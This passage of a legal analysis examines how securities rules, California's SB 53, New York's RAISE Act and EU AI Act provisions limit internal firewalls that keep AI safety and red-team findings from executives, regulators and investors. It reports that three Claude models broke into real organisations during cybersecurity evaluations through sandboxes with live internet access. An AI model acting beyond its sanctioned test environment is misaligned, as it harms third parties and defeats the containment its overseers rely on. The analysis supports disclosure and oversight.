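Anthropic has had to maintain disclosure controls since it listed its shares in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations because supposedly isolated test environments had live internet access. The controls should pass on test findings of this kind.

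Suppose an evaluation team at Anthropic makes a similar discovery in 2027, and an internal firewall keeps it from the lawyers and accountants preparing the quarterly report. If the discovery matters enough to investors to belong in the report, the chief executive would be certifying controls that the company's own policy had kept from working. The SEC could bring a case like the one against First American without showing that anyone meant to mislead investors.

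Most safety findings would not matter much to investors. For example, a wrong answer that engineers correct before release is unlikely to affect anyone's decision to buy shares. Anthropic could therefore restrict its red team's results to a small group, as long as someone in it understood the company's disclosure duties and could pass on what investors needed to know.

The rules are stricter for the documents Anthropic used in selling its shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a materially untrue statement or misleading omission in its registration statement even if nobody there knew of the error, so an information barrier cannot protect it. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the US Supreme Court called this liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and the officers who sign can avoid liability by proving that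 they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate. That would be hard for an executive who had agreed not to see the safety team's reports.

An investor checking Anthropic's filings should compare their statements about testing, isolated environments and safeguards, and their warnings about future risks, with what the company's evaluators had found when each filing was made. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over quarterly reports that left out a privacy flaw its staff had already found. The judges reasoned that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead if it has already happened. A warning that Claude "could" break into other organisations' systems could mislead in the same way if it did not mention the July disclosure.

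Another SEC rule requires a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. An information barrier that kept the incident from the people who make the decision would be a poor excuse for delay. But the rule concerns incidents affecting the company's own systems and information, so it might not cover an attack by the company's AI agent on somebody else.

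### False statements made in ignorance

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, the prohibition also covers statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

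An employee behind a barrier can easily show good faith, but it is harder to show that the statement was reasonable. A marketing manager who asked the safety team and received a wrong answer has acted reasonably, but a company that assigns people to describe its risks while forbidding them to learn about those risks probably has not. Neither prohibition covers the word "safe" in variant A, because wrong doses in ordinary medical answers are not a catastrophic risk as the Acts define it.

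Both Acts also require developers to share some findings across the barrier. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Its framework must describe how it reviews those assessments when deciding on a release. If the developer commits in the framework to having a release committee read the assessments, a firewall that keeps them from the committee violates the framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

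The EU's AI Office can require a developer to answer questions. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about model safety and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if they were only negligent. A compliance officer who relies only on information from her side of a barrier may honestly give an incomplete answer, and the company would then have to explain why it chose her to reply.

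### Whistleblowers and the limits of a firewall policy

SB 53 also restricts what a firewall policy can forbid. A frontier developer must not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This rule applies when she has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act.

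So a red-teamer who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon may report it to her manager even if the firewall policy forbids it. She has no similar right to tell a product manager who has no authority over her and no responsibility for such risks. The prohibition also covers contracts, so a developer could not use a confidentiality agreement like the one in variant B to stop her from warning her manager about a catastrophic danger that a partner had disclosed.

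Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except that a report does not go to anyone it accuses of wrongdoing. A barrier therefore cannot lawfully keep a report from the rest of the leadership for more than a quarter. Once those leaders have received it, the developer can hardly claim that they had no warning.

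The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists employee whistleblower protections as a feature of California's law, whereas New York's has a developer registration scheme. New York's general labour law, however, protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Securities law also limits internal secrecy. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC didn't know of anyone whom the statement had kept from reporting. A firewall policy that forbids the safety team to speak to "anyone outside the team" could break the same rule, so it needs an explicit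 exception for regulators.

According to Help Net Security, the EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, who can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Signatories of the Code also promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

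These protections allow people to speak but do not require them to. A tester who assumes the firewall policy binds her may stay silent even though the law would protect her. SB 53 therefore requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year.

The Code entitles the people responsible for risk to information, so they don't have to rely on a colleague being brave enough to report it. A developer can meet the Code's requirements on responsibility by making senior managers of research and products, such as a head of product, responsible for the systemic risks their work creates, while a different executive monitors those risks. All of these people must have appropriate "access to information and knowledge". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists that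 access as a resource the developer must allocate, along with staff, money and computing power. A firewall that hid a serious biological-weapons finding from the head of product would be hard to reconcile with this. The Code would be less help with the wrong doses in variant A, because it covers large-scale dangers, not every fault that could kill a patient.
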